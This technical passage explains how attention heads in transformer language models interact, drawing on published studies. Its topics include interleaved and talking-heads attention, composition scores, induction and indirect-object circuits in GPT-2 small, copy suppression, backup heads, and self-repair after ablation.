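Each head scores every pseudo-query against every pseudo-key, so it has $P^2$ score tables of size $N \times N$ instead of one. The patterns are not fully independent, because a pseudo-query's weights sum to 1 over all $NP$ positions. More weight in one of its $P$ patterns leaves less for the others, much as it does across heads in Bayes-softmax.

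This layer cannot be folded into a standard one. Consider a text in which every token is the same. A standard head's weights make no difference there, because all the values are equal, and the output is a linear function of the token. Now give a head two pseudo-heads, the second with the signs of its query, key and value reversed. If the ordinary score is $s$, the first pseudo-query gives scores of $s$ and $-s$ to values $v$ and $-v$, and the output is

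$$\frac{e^s - e^{-s}}{e^s + e^{-s}}\, v = \tanh(s)\, v$$

which is not linear, because $s$ also depends on the token. (The published proof reverses the query and key but leaves the value unchanged. The output is then just $v$, so the proof needs this correction.)

#### The polynomial task

The paper's main theoretical argument uses a graph, a set of points with links between them. If the matrix $A$ records the links and $X$ holds information about each point, then $AX$ collects information from one step away and $A^2X$ from two steps away. The task is to produce $X, AX, \ldots, A^{k-1}X$ in a single layer. This task represents questions that need several steps, such as using "Mary picked up the football" and "Mary went to the kitchen" to work out where the football is.

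For simplicity, the proof leaves out the softmax. A standard head then produces one table, so it can supply one power of $A$, and $k$ powers take $k$ heads. Interleaved heads can multiply a power from the query by a power from the key. For nine powers, three heads are enough:

| | Key $A^0$ | Key $A^1$ | Key $A^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query $A^0$ | $A^0$ | $A^1$ | $A^2$ |
| Query $A^3$ | $A^3$ | $A^4$ | $A^5$ |
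| Query $A^6$ | $A^6$ | $A^7$ | $A^8$ |

In general, $\lceil\sqrt{k}\,\rceil$ heads suffice, and the number of query and key parameters falls in the same proportion. The number of value parameters does not fall, because each head has to send $\sqrt{k}$ different results to separate places in the output.

The construction writes the powers of $A$ into the query and key matrices, so it works for one fixed graph. In a language task, the links between facts change with every text, and the layer would have to infer them. Adding the softmax would also make the three entries in each row of the table compete. The argument therefore shows that crossing a few queries and keys can produce many patterns, but not that training will find useful ones.

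#### Results

Duvvuri and colleagues trained models with 2.4 billion parameters and 20 heads per layer on 240 billion tokens. Attention over $NP$ positions takes about $P^2$ times as much computation, so they matched the baseline's computation by restricting attention to short windows in four of every five layers. The table shows accuracy on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) before and after fine-tuning on worked solutions, and on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and coding (MBPP) after fine-tuning only. The mathematics scores after fine-tuning use the most common of 16 answers, and the coding score counts a problem as solved if any of 10 attempts succeeds.

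| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH-500, after | MBPP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.6% | 48.4% | 15.6% | 41.2% |
| Standard with windows | 6.8% | 46.9% | 15.0% | 41.9% |
| Talking heads | 5.5% | 49.4% | 18.2% | 43.1% |
| Differential | 5.5% | 53.5% | 18.0% | 39.2% |
| Interleaved | 8.3% | 54.2% | 18.4% | 41.6% |

Interleaved attention leads in mathematics, but after fine-tuning the differential model is within a point of it. Talking heads does best at coding.

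Interleaved attention also uses windows, so the standard model with windows is an important control. On RULER, after training on longer texts, the standard model averaged 35.0%, the standard model with windows 40.6% and the interleaved model 44.0%. Windows alone could account for more than half of the improvement over the standard model. The paper also reports inconsistent gains on the RULER task of retrieving one of several similar facts. The abstract gives a relative gain of 10 to 20% over full attention, while the results section gives 27%, 32% and 112% for three text lengths.

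### Can fixed mixing stay unused?

Peng and colleagues claim that talking-heads mixing falls back to ordinary attention at small learning rates. If they are right, a model can have the connections between heads and never learn to use them.

They trained a version of their own design that mixes keys and values without the rescaling, and treated it as an improved form of talking heads. Their experiment did not include the original talking-heads design. They report that the version without rescaling behaved "nearly identical to the baseline Transformer", so they left it out of their plots and tables. They do not show its learned matrices or how its behaviour changed with the learning rate.

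The similar loss suggests that mixing keys and values did not help, but the model may still have used it. This kind of mixing can be folded into the key and value matrices, so a model with large off-diagonal coefficients can compute the same function as one with none. The experiment is also weak evidence about mixing attention patterns, which can do things that mixing keys and values cannot.

They support the claim with an argument about a single training step. If the layer uses the product of a mixing matrix $C$ and a weight matrix $W$, one step changes the product to

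$$(C + \Delta C)(W + \Delta W) \approx CW + \Delta C\, W + C\, \Delta W$$

They drop the term $\Delta C\, \Delta W$ because it is tiny at small learning rates, and conclude that the product trains much like an ordinary matrix. But the remaining terms depend on $C$ and $W$. If $C$ and $W are single numbers $c$ and $w$, with a gradient $g$ on the product $cw$ and a learning rate $\eta$, plain gradient descent changes the product by about $-\eta g(c^2 + w^2)$, whereas it would change an ordinary weight by $-\eta g$. With $w = 0.1$, the product's step is about 1.01 times the ordinary one when $c = 1$ and about 4 times when $c = 2$. Lowering the learning rate does not change these ratios, but the argument still makes a fallback plausible when the mixing starts near the identity and the weights are small.

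Knocking-heads attention is a counterexample to the more general claim that such a product needs a nonlinear step to be useful. Its linear value matrix also folds into the weights, with no nonlinear step in between, yet it lowered the loss from 1.856 to 1.839.

The dense maps that Shazeer and colleagues found in a trained BERT in 2020 are weaker evidence than they seem, because a map that starts with random entries would be dense even if training barely changed it. The lower perplexity of their T5 models is better evidence that mixing did something useful.

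The two reports do not directly conflict, because they cover different operations and one describes the maps while the other describes the model's performance. The training conditions also differed. The T5 models learned to fill in missing text from about 34 billion input tokens, using the Adafactor optimiser and a learning rate that fell with the inverse square root of the step count. The 2026 models learned to predict the next token from 500 billion tokens, using AdamW and a cosine schedule. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so the learning rate is only one possible cause.

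The results would really conflict if pattern mixing also lost its advantage in models that predict the next token. In the 405M ablation by Xiao and colleagues, fixed maps clearly lowered the model's perplexity, which suggests that mixing still helps such models at that size. The evidence for larger models is weaker. In the 2.4-billion-parameter comparison, talking heads did no better than standard attention at mathematics before fine-tuning, but scores were around 5%, too low to tell us much about whether the model used its maps.

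A direct test would be to initialize the maps to the identity, train the original talking-heads design at several learning rates, and then reset the maps to the identity in the trained models. If the loss barely changed, the models had not learned to use the mixing.

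## How heads steer the attention of later heads in ordinary transformers

Most language models have no step that mixes heads, so a head can influence another head's attention only if it is in an earlier layer. It does this through the residual stream, by changing the later head's queries or keys.

Let $o_i$ be what the earlier head writes at position $i$, $x_i$ the rest of the stream there, and $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ the later head's QK circuit. Leaving out layer normalisation, the later head's score for token $j$ splits into two terms:

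$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i + o_i)^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \frac{o_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The second term is the earlier head's contribution, which excites the later head's attention to token $j$ when positive and inhibits it when negative. This formula is for Q-composition. In K-composition, the earlier head writes at position $j$, so the extra term is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, o_j / \sqrt{d_k}$. In both cases, the earlier head's attention weights affect the later head only through the earlier head's output, whereas a composition map would give the later head an attention pattern.

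Through V-composition, two heads in successive layers that each attend to the previous token can together move information forward by two tokens. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the matrix product $A^2A^1$, which applies the first head's pattern and then the second's, whereas a composition map adds patterns together. In their small two-layer model, removing the contribution of all such pairs had little effect on the loss.

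### The composition score

To find out which heads could communicate, Elhage and colleagues compare weight matrices without running the model. For K-composition between head 1 and a later head 2, the composition score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^2\, W_{OV}^1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^2 \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^1 \rVert_F}$$

where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when head 1 writes in directions that head 2's keys read. Q-composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^2$, and V-composition uses $W_{OV}^2$. They then subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

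In the original results for the two-layer model, the only large scores were for K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. This was partly due to a software bug. According to a correction on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site that published the paper, the code responded strongly to one specific kind of link and filtered out others. The corrected scores still show the original link, and also show one from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

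A norm is never negative, so the score can't distinguish excitation from inhibition. It also doesn't measure how often the earlier head writes anything useful. It has another weakness in larger models, where heads may communicate through only a few of their dimensions.

GPT-2 small has heads of 64 dimensions and a residual stream of 768. Suppose two heads each use all 64 of their directions equally:

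| How the directions match | Composition score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.036 |
| One direction matches exactly, the other 63 at random | 0.039 |
| All 64 match exactly | 0.125 |

A one-dimensional channel raises the score by less than a tenth, an increase that ordinary variation between heads could easily hide. The maximum here is also far below 1. *formalizing composition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a score should equal 1 exactly when the later matrix maps none of the earlier one's nonzero outputs to zero. The standard score does not meet this condition, since it gives 0.125 for two heads that match completely.

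### Excitation in the induction circuit

The heads that stood out in the two-layer model form an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. In the text "A B C A B", the next token should be C, because C followed B the first time.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the token before and writes that token's identity. At C, it writes "B".
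2. In the second layer, an induction head at the last B forms a query for "B". Its keys read what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at C matches.
3. The induction head attends to C and copies it to the output.

Suppose a match gives a score of 5 and anything else gives 0:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Previous-token head writes | nothing | A | B | C | A |
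| Induction head's score from position 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Induction head's weight | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without the previous-token head, all five scores would be 0 and each token would get a weight of 0.20. If that head put only half its attention on B at position 3, it would write a signal half as strong, so the score for C would be 2.5 and its weight 0.75.

Mixing the two heads' patterns would not have this effect, because the previous-token head attends from position 5 to position 4. Adding its pattern to the induction head's would raise attention to A, the wrong token. The previous-token head's useful attention was at position 3, where it left a signal that any later position can use.

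Elhage and colleagues tested the account on random tokens repeated three times, where normal word statistics don't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also cites ablations showing that in models without MLPs, induction heads support in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve predictions.

### How many heads feed an induction head

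The minimal circuit has one sender and one receiver, but trained models can have several of each. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer models without MLPs on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the digits for their labels. The answer here is 0. The labels were random in each sequence, so the model had to look them up in the context.

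They identified three previous-token heads in the first layer by inspecting attention patterns. In ablations, each of the three was enough on its own to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. They conclude that the wiring is many-to-many, meaning that a previous-token head can feed several induction heads and an induction head can use several previous-token heads. This resembles one-to-many and many-to-one sharing of attention patterns, except that the heads share signals. The single-head result would also fit a model in which each previous-token head fed a different induction head, so the conclusion depends on the fuller set of ablations. The single-head result also concerns what each previous-token head can do alone, which may differ from how much it contributes when all three are present.

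The receivers were redundant too. Removing the strongest of the eight second-layer heads lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and keeping that head alone still gave 98% accuracy. Removing any other head made almost no difference.

Another experiment tested the effect of a sending head's attention pattern separately from that of its output. Singh and colleagues forced one first-layer head to attend perfectly to the previous token from the start of training. The loss still stayed flat for a while and then dropped over a similar period. When they also supplied the head's output and kept it separate from the rest of the residual stream, the drop took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. The right attention pattern alone was little help to the induction head, which also needed an output it could read. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from supplying the output and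 how much from keeping it separate.

### Inhibition in the indirect-object circuit

The best-studied case of inhibition is GPT-2 small's completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues explain the answer, "Mary", with a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Two of these classes suppress the answer or take over when other heads are missing. The other five form a chain from the repeated name to the answer:

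1. At "went", previous-token heads such as 4.11 write that the token before was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads such as 3.0 attend to the first "John" and write that the name is a repeat. Induction heads such as 5.5 attend to "went" and write a similar signal.
3. At the final "to", the S-Inhibition Heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John" and copy the signal.
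4. Also at "to", the Name Movers form queries that include this signal. They attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy "Mary" to the output.

The chain uses all three kinds of composition. Head 4.11 changes the keys of head 5.5, head 3.0 changes the values of the S-Inhibition Heads, and the S-Inhibition Heads change the queries of the Name Movers.

Suppose a Name Mover would give "Mary" and both occurrences of "John" a score of 3, with negligible scores for everything else. Each of the three then gets a third of the attention. If the signal subtracts 3 from both scores for "John", the weight on "Mary" rises to 0.91, although its score hasn't changed.

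A negative entry in a composition map would subtract the S-Inhibition Heads' attention pattern. Since these heads attend to the second "John", this would mainly lower the Name Movers' attention to that token. The signal the S-Inhibition Heads actually send also lowers attention to the first "John", as the path-patching test showed.

That test supports the link between the two classes of heads, but it replaces everything the senders write, so it can't show which part matters. The mechanism is also not completely reliable. GPT-2 small completed 79.7% of such sentences correctly in a test run for *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

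### A channel of one or two dimensions

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the signal in the weights. At first they used the ordinary composition score, but pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They then split each head's matrix with a singular value decomposition:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

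Each of the 64 pieces reads one direction, $v_k$, and writes one direction, $u_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. Scoring the pieces separately reveals a narrow channel. In the example with one matching direction, the matching piece would score 0.125 with the later head, while the other 63 would score about 0.036.

In GPT-2 small, one piece of S-Inhibition Head 8.6 had a score with Name Mover 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the average for Head 8.6. Each of the other S-Inhibition Heads also had one dominant piece, and duplicate-token head 3.0 had two pieces that matched the S-Inhibition Heads.

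To check that the model uses these channels, Merullo and colleagues deleted pieces from the weights and measured head 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the best-matching piece of one head usually lowered this difference by 7 to 14%, though head 7.3 made little difference. They also kept a single piece of each S-Inhibition Head and deleted the rest:

| What remains of each S-Inhibition Head | Attention to "Mary" minus attention to "John" |
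|---|---|
| Everything | about 0.7 |
| The piece that best matches the Name Mover | about 0.3 |
| The piece with the largest singular value | 0.04 |

The best-matching pieces preserve a little under half of the effect, far more than the pieces that write most strongly. The rest of the effect depends on other parts of the heads.

#### What the signal contains

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the signal carries the name or its position. They replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction that its best-matching piece writes. They chose the multiple themselves, so the output contained no information from the sentence. Multiples of one sign made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and multiples of the other sign made it avoid the second, whichever name the sentence repeated. The signal is therefore a kind of pointer to a position, and the Name Mover's keys must contain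 enough information about order for the signal to select one name.

Changing attention doesn't necessarily change the answer, so they also swapped the content of the channel between pairs of sentences. On average, this removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the two names, and it reversed the model's preference in 35% of cases. The corresponding figures for a baseline from earlier work were −8% and 0%. A direction that earlier researchers had optimised for this purpose did somewhat better than the channel, with 111.5% and 45.1%. The channel is evidently a major route by which the model chooses the name, though other routes often preserve its original preference.

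The S-Inhibition Heads are also active in ordinary web text, particularly in lists. In a sequence like "serotonin, dopamine, and", they attend to the earlier items, which suggests that they help the model avoid repetition in general.

#### An excitatory link found from the weights

When Merullo and colleagues searched for other heads that could affect Name Mover 9.9, head 8.3 had the highest score. It tends to attend to words that could plausibly come next, such as "book" after "I saw the book. I am reading the". In their tests, its attention averaged about 35% for nouns that suited the verb and 5% for nouns that did not.

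Adding a multiple of the signal from head 8.3 raised head 9.9's attention to the same words from 9% to 12% on average, though the results were inconsistent across examples. This may be an excitatory counterpart to the S-Inhibition Heads. The score is also a poor guide to the size of an effect, since deleting the best-matching piece of head 8.3 changed the inhibition measure by less than 0.01 in the Mary-and-John sentences.

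### Recalling an item from a list

A pointer needs only two settings to choose between two names, but more to choose from a longer list. Merullo and colleagues designed a task in which a text lists several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing object. GPT-2 small gets worse at this as the list grows and tends to name the last item of the first list.

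With more than two objects, varying a single channel moved the Name Mover's attention only to the first or last item. Varying the best-matching pieces of three S-Inhibition Heads together could also move it to the other items. Each item had its own region in this three-dimensional space. The regions shrank as the list grew, and at around nine or ten items they began to break up.

The researchers then set the three channels to the region for the correct item. Accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The later heads can therefore use a better signal than the model normally supplies.

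This doesn't show that crowding in the channel causes the original errors. The researchers needed to know the answer's position to set the channel, and the unmodified model may fail because earlier heads never identify the missing item. Crowding better explains why the intervention helps less with longer lists even when the chosen position is right.

### Sentences that repeat both names

In the usual account of the indirect-object circuit, the model finds the repeated name, suppresses it and outputs the other name. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this account on sentences where that rule should fail. They inserted "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so that both names occur twice, and in another version they mentioned Mary three times.

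The table gives the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" for the full model and for the circuit alone, where average activations replace all other paths.

| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The full model does worse but still favours "Mary". With two occurrences, its average logit difference corresponds to giving "Mary" about 89% of the two names' combined probability. The circuit alone does better than the model it is meant to explain, which is evidence against the explanation.

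Nainani and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the test procedure. The original circuit connects the duplicate-token and induction heads only to the second "John", because no other token mattered in the original sentences. Cutting every other path therefore removes the signal about the second "Mary" and leaves only the signal about "John". S-Inhibition Head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but attends mostly to "John" in the isolated circuit.

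The full model's weaker preference for "Mary" fits this divided attention. The links between the classes of heads still seem to be there. When the researchers searched for circuits again on the altered sentences, they found all the original heads, and the connections overlapped with the original ones by 92% and 85%. These heads interact on a wider range of sentences, but "suppress the repeated name" is too simple a description of what they do together.

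### Tracing the signal through individual weights

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, reanalysed the circuit with a finer decomposition. They split each of GPT-2 small's 72 weight matrices into 6,144 components. As in the singular value decomposition, each component reads one direction and writes another, but only about 32 are active at any token. They trained the components to reproduce both the matrix's output and the residual stream activations, which makes it easier to label a component by the texts that activate it.

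On the original Mary-and-John sentence, the components connect much as the earlier account predicts. Head 3.0 has a component that responds to repeated names, and head 5.5 has one that responds to repeated sequences. Both contribute to value components in S-Inhibition Head 8.6 that respond to names, and more strongly to names that have already occurred. Head 8.6 then writes components that contribute to the queries of both Name Mover 9.6, which raises the answer's logit, and head 11.10, which lowers it.

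Deleting one query component and one key component from head 8.6 strongly reduced its attention to the second "John". This is good evidence about what determines where head 8.6 attends. The evidence for the links between heads is weaker, because it comes from a score for how much one component contributes to another. The score leaves out layer normalisation, and the researchers often ranked a component only against others in the same sending head. Their weight edits changed attention within single heads but did not cut the connections between heads.

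The analysis also doesn't fully explain the induction step. In head 5.5, the important pair of components matches "name" with "token after a name", and deleting the pair removed the induction pattern. But in this sentence "and" follows "Mary" just as "went" follows "John", so the pair alone can't explain why the head picks "went". Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they found no component for "token after John".

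Similarly, Merullo and colleagues found no narrow channel between heads 4.11 and 5.5. This may be because an induction head has to match thousands of different tokens, which takes many dimensions, while a signal to avoid the first name needs only one.

One study finds that head 8.6 outputs a pointer to a position, while the other finds components in its output and labels them by their effect on names and pronouns. The evidence for a pointer is stronger, because the intervention worked with the names in either order. In a single sentence, "John" is both the second name and the male one, so position and content can't be separated. Head 8.6 may well write information about both. The component with the strongest estimated effect on the answer, which promotes female pronouns, contributed little to the queries of either later head.

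### Beyond GPT-2 small

The same kind of inhibition appears in at least one other small model, Pythia-160m. Using path patching, Merullo and colleagues identified one S-Inhibition Head, 6.6, that acts on a mover head, 9.5, again mainly through a single piece. Adding this piece to checkpoints from earlier in training strengthened their inhibition, and subtracting the piece weakened it.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. Elhage and colleagues report that large models also form many induction heads through K-composition with previous-token heads. On the list task, models with up to 6.9 billion parameters also get worse as lists grow, though more slowly than GPT-2 small. Those tests measured only accuracy, so they don't show that the larger models use the same channel.

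The standard Q- and K-composition scores also don't apply to many recent models, because these models use rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. A head then has no single QK matrix for all pairs of tokens. Cao and colleagues decomposed an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and could edit its components selectively. But they analysed only that one matrix in the model, so they have traced signals from head to head only in GPT-2 small.

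## Heads that suppress an answer and heads that compensate for a missing one

The S-Inhibition Heads change where later heads attend. A head can also counteract another head without changing its attention, by writing the opposite of what that head wrote. Suppose a Name Mover puts 0.9 of its attention on "Mary" and so adds 3 to that name's logit. Cutting this attention to 0.3 would reduce the contribution to 1. Another head could have the same effect on the output by subtracting 2 from the logit of "Mary", but the Name Mover would still attend to "Mary" and write 3. In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 counteract Name Movers by this kind of subtraction.

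Heads that suppress an answer complicate ablation experiments. If a researcher removes a head that promotes a word, a suppressing head has less to suppress, so the output changes less than expected.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain this suppression of names as one case of something head 10.7 does in all kinds of text. Take the text "All's fair in love and", where the next word should be "war":

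1. Earlier heads and MLPs predict a word that has already appeared, "love".
2. This prediction enters head 10.7's query, and the head attends back to "love".
3. The head's OV circuit lowers the logit of the word it attends to.

Suppose "love" has a logit of 5 after step 1, "war" has 4, and all other words have negligible probability. The model then gives "war" a probability of 27%. If head 10.7 subtracts 2 from the logit of "love", the probability of "war" rises to 73%.

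Step 2 is Q-composition. The earlier components excite the head's attention to a word, and the head then reduces their effect on the output. In the Mary-and-John sentences, the Name Movers in layer 9 predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and suppresses it, even though it is the right answer. Across ordinary text, however, the head lowers the model's loss.

The head's weights support this account. For each word in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues took the vector that the model uses to score that word as the next token, used it as the query in the QK circuit, and compared it with the keys for every word. For 95.7% of words, the word's own key scored highest. The match was much weaker when the query represented a word already in the text rather than a predicted one, so the head does more than match a word with itself. In the OV circuit, 84.7% of words were among the ten whose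 logits fell most when the head attended to them.

### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues estimate that copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. To measure this, they stripped the head down in two ways:

- At each position, they kept only what the head wrote from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next. They replaced the rest with averages.
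- From each remaining token, they kept only the part of the output that lowered that token's own logit.

They then compared the model's predictions with the originals using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $D_{\text{strip}}$ is the average divergence with the stripped head, and $D_{\text{abl}}$ is the average divergence when the head's direct contribution to the output is just its average value, the share explained is

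$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{strip}}}{D_{\text{abl}}} = 76.9\%$$

The first restriction alone preserved 95.2% of the effect and the second alone preserved 81.1%, so most of what the account misses is in the head's output.

The figure overstates how complete the account is. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, so the missing 23.1% corresponds to logit errors about half as large as those from removing the head ($\sqrt{0.231} \approx 0.48$). The stripped head also keeps its original attention weights on the remaining tokens, so the test doesn't show what determines them. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

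The behaviour occurs in more than one task and more than one model. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, head 10.7 lowers the logit of the token that would continue the repetition, the opposite of what an induction head does. In GPT-2 medium, the test of the QK circuit identifies two of the three heads that lower the correct name's logit the most. The Pythia models also have copy suppression, but it is weaker.

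### Why training might favour suppression

Wang and colleagues suggested that the negative heads help the model hedge. A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right word, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Suppose repeating an earlier word would be right 80% of the time, and all other words are treated as one alternative. A model that gives the repeated word a probability of 99% has an average loss of 0.93, while one that gives it 80% has a loss of 0.50. Subtracting 3.2 from the repeated word's logit would lower its probability from 99% to 80%.

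Head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident, while most heads make it more overconfident. (The paper also states that removing the head's direct effect makes the model underconfident, though this result implies the opposite.) But better calibration may only be a side effect. Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so early heads may learn to copy them too readily, and later heads may learn to correct this.

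McDougall and colleagues also consider whether negative heads might suppress a tendency to repeat the current word. GPT-2 has this tendency built in because it uses the same matrix to read words in and to score them at the output. The Pythia models use separate matrices, however, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Calibration alone doesn't explain why the model needs a separate head, because the copying heads could learn to write less. A later head may do better because it can respond to the combined prediction of all earlier components. One could test these ideas by checking whether negative heads appear in training at the same time as the copying they suppress.

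### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers, which they had expected to be essential, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They selected the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the removal and named them Backup Name Mover Heads. In the intact model, four of these already behave much like Name Movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two mainly copy "John".

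McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating the Name Movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the total compensation. Backup heads also contributed, but by a different mechanism:

| | When the Name Movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | After the Name Movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | attend to it more | lowers its logit | suppress it less |
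| Backup heads | attend to it less | raises its logit | copy it more |

The Name Movers therefore excite the negative heads' attention and inhibit the backup heads' attention. Removing the Name Movers shifts the output of both groups towards "Mary".

The two kinds of head also seem to respond to different signals. McDougall and colleagues ablated the Name Movers and passed the resulting change in their output to the later heads' queries, leaving out the part of that change that points towards "Mary" in the output. Most backup heads still compensated about as much as before, so they must depend on something else the Name Movers write.

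Negative heads can also compensate for each other. Once head 10.7 has lowered a word's logit, head 11.10 has less to suppress, so removing 10.7 often makes 11.10 suppress the word more.

### Compensation in larger models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. In one example, doing this to the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

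Later MLPs also compensated. Many of them normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the answer was ablated. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, attention and MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention accounted for more of the compensation after early ablations, while MLPs accounted for almost all of it after ablations at layer 23.

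Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, yet it compensates, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation, though it may have strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual heads on ordinary text in several models, including Pythia-1B and Llama-7B, by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. The models didn't seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token and induction heads, although Rushing and Nanda describe this evidence as anecdotal.

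### How a loss of 3 becomes a loss of 1

Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit of the right word. A suppressing head, a backup head and the final normalisation all respond when a researcher removes A:

| | Intact | Head A removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Suppressing head | −1.5 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| Backup head | +0.5 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Everything else | +6.0 | +6.0 | 0 |
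| Effect of rescaling | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Logit of the right word | 8.0 | 7.0 | −1.0 |

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Here that is $-1 - (-3) = 2$, so self-repair offsets two thirds of the lost direct effect.

The rescaling comes from the last layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains, in this example by about 4.5%, without any component having to detect that something is missing.

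Rushing and Nanda observed this with head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text, on 99% when they used an average, and on all of them when they used zero. They estimate that, across models, rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this as a rough indication. In their summary, they describe the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the example above, rescaling restores 10% of head A's direct effect but provides 15% of the self-repair.

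In the MLPs, a few neurons often do much of the compensating. When one head was removed from Llama-7B, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the final MLP layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Such neurons often lower the right word's logit in the intact model and lower it less when the head is missing. But different neurons do this on different texts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

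#### Is it really repair?

A response that looks like repair may be part of the model's normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even without any ablation. MLPs do most of the reversing, while attention layers tend to reinforce each other. When the researchers doubled a layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they cancelled the output, the next layer sometimes wrote in the direction of the missing output.

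These results concern whole layers, so they don't show how individual heads interact. The pattern is also absent in GPT-2, the model family in which copy suppression is best understood. Averaging over whole layers can evidently hide suppression by a single head.

Backup heads need a further explanation because they start doing something rather than just suppressing less. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer improves the model's current prediction, and that several heads can do the same job. The first head to do the job also signals that it is done, and without that signal a later head does it. Their finding that backup heads copy names when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read supports this idea. However, Rushing and Nanda call it speculative, and it fits poorly with heads that have no apparent backup.

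### What single ablations miss

Head A contributes 3 directly, but the model loses only 1 without it because other heads compensate. Ranking heads by ablation alone therefore underestimates heads with good backups.

Rushing and Nanda think this compensation is a limited problem for finding circuits. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even when other components partially compensate for them. Mistakes are more likely for borderline heads. To remove some of the artificial compensation, Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

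To find out whether two heads depend on each other, a researcher has to remove them together. If $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the drops in the logit from removing each head alone, and $\Delta_{AB}$ is the drop from removing both, the interaction is

$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

It is zero if the two effects add up. The table applies this to the example above, without rescaling and assuming that the suppressing and backup heads respond only to A. The last row shows a chain of two heads that adds 4 to the logit only if both are present, like a previous-token head and an induction head with no backups.

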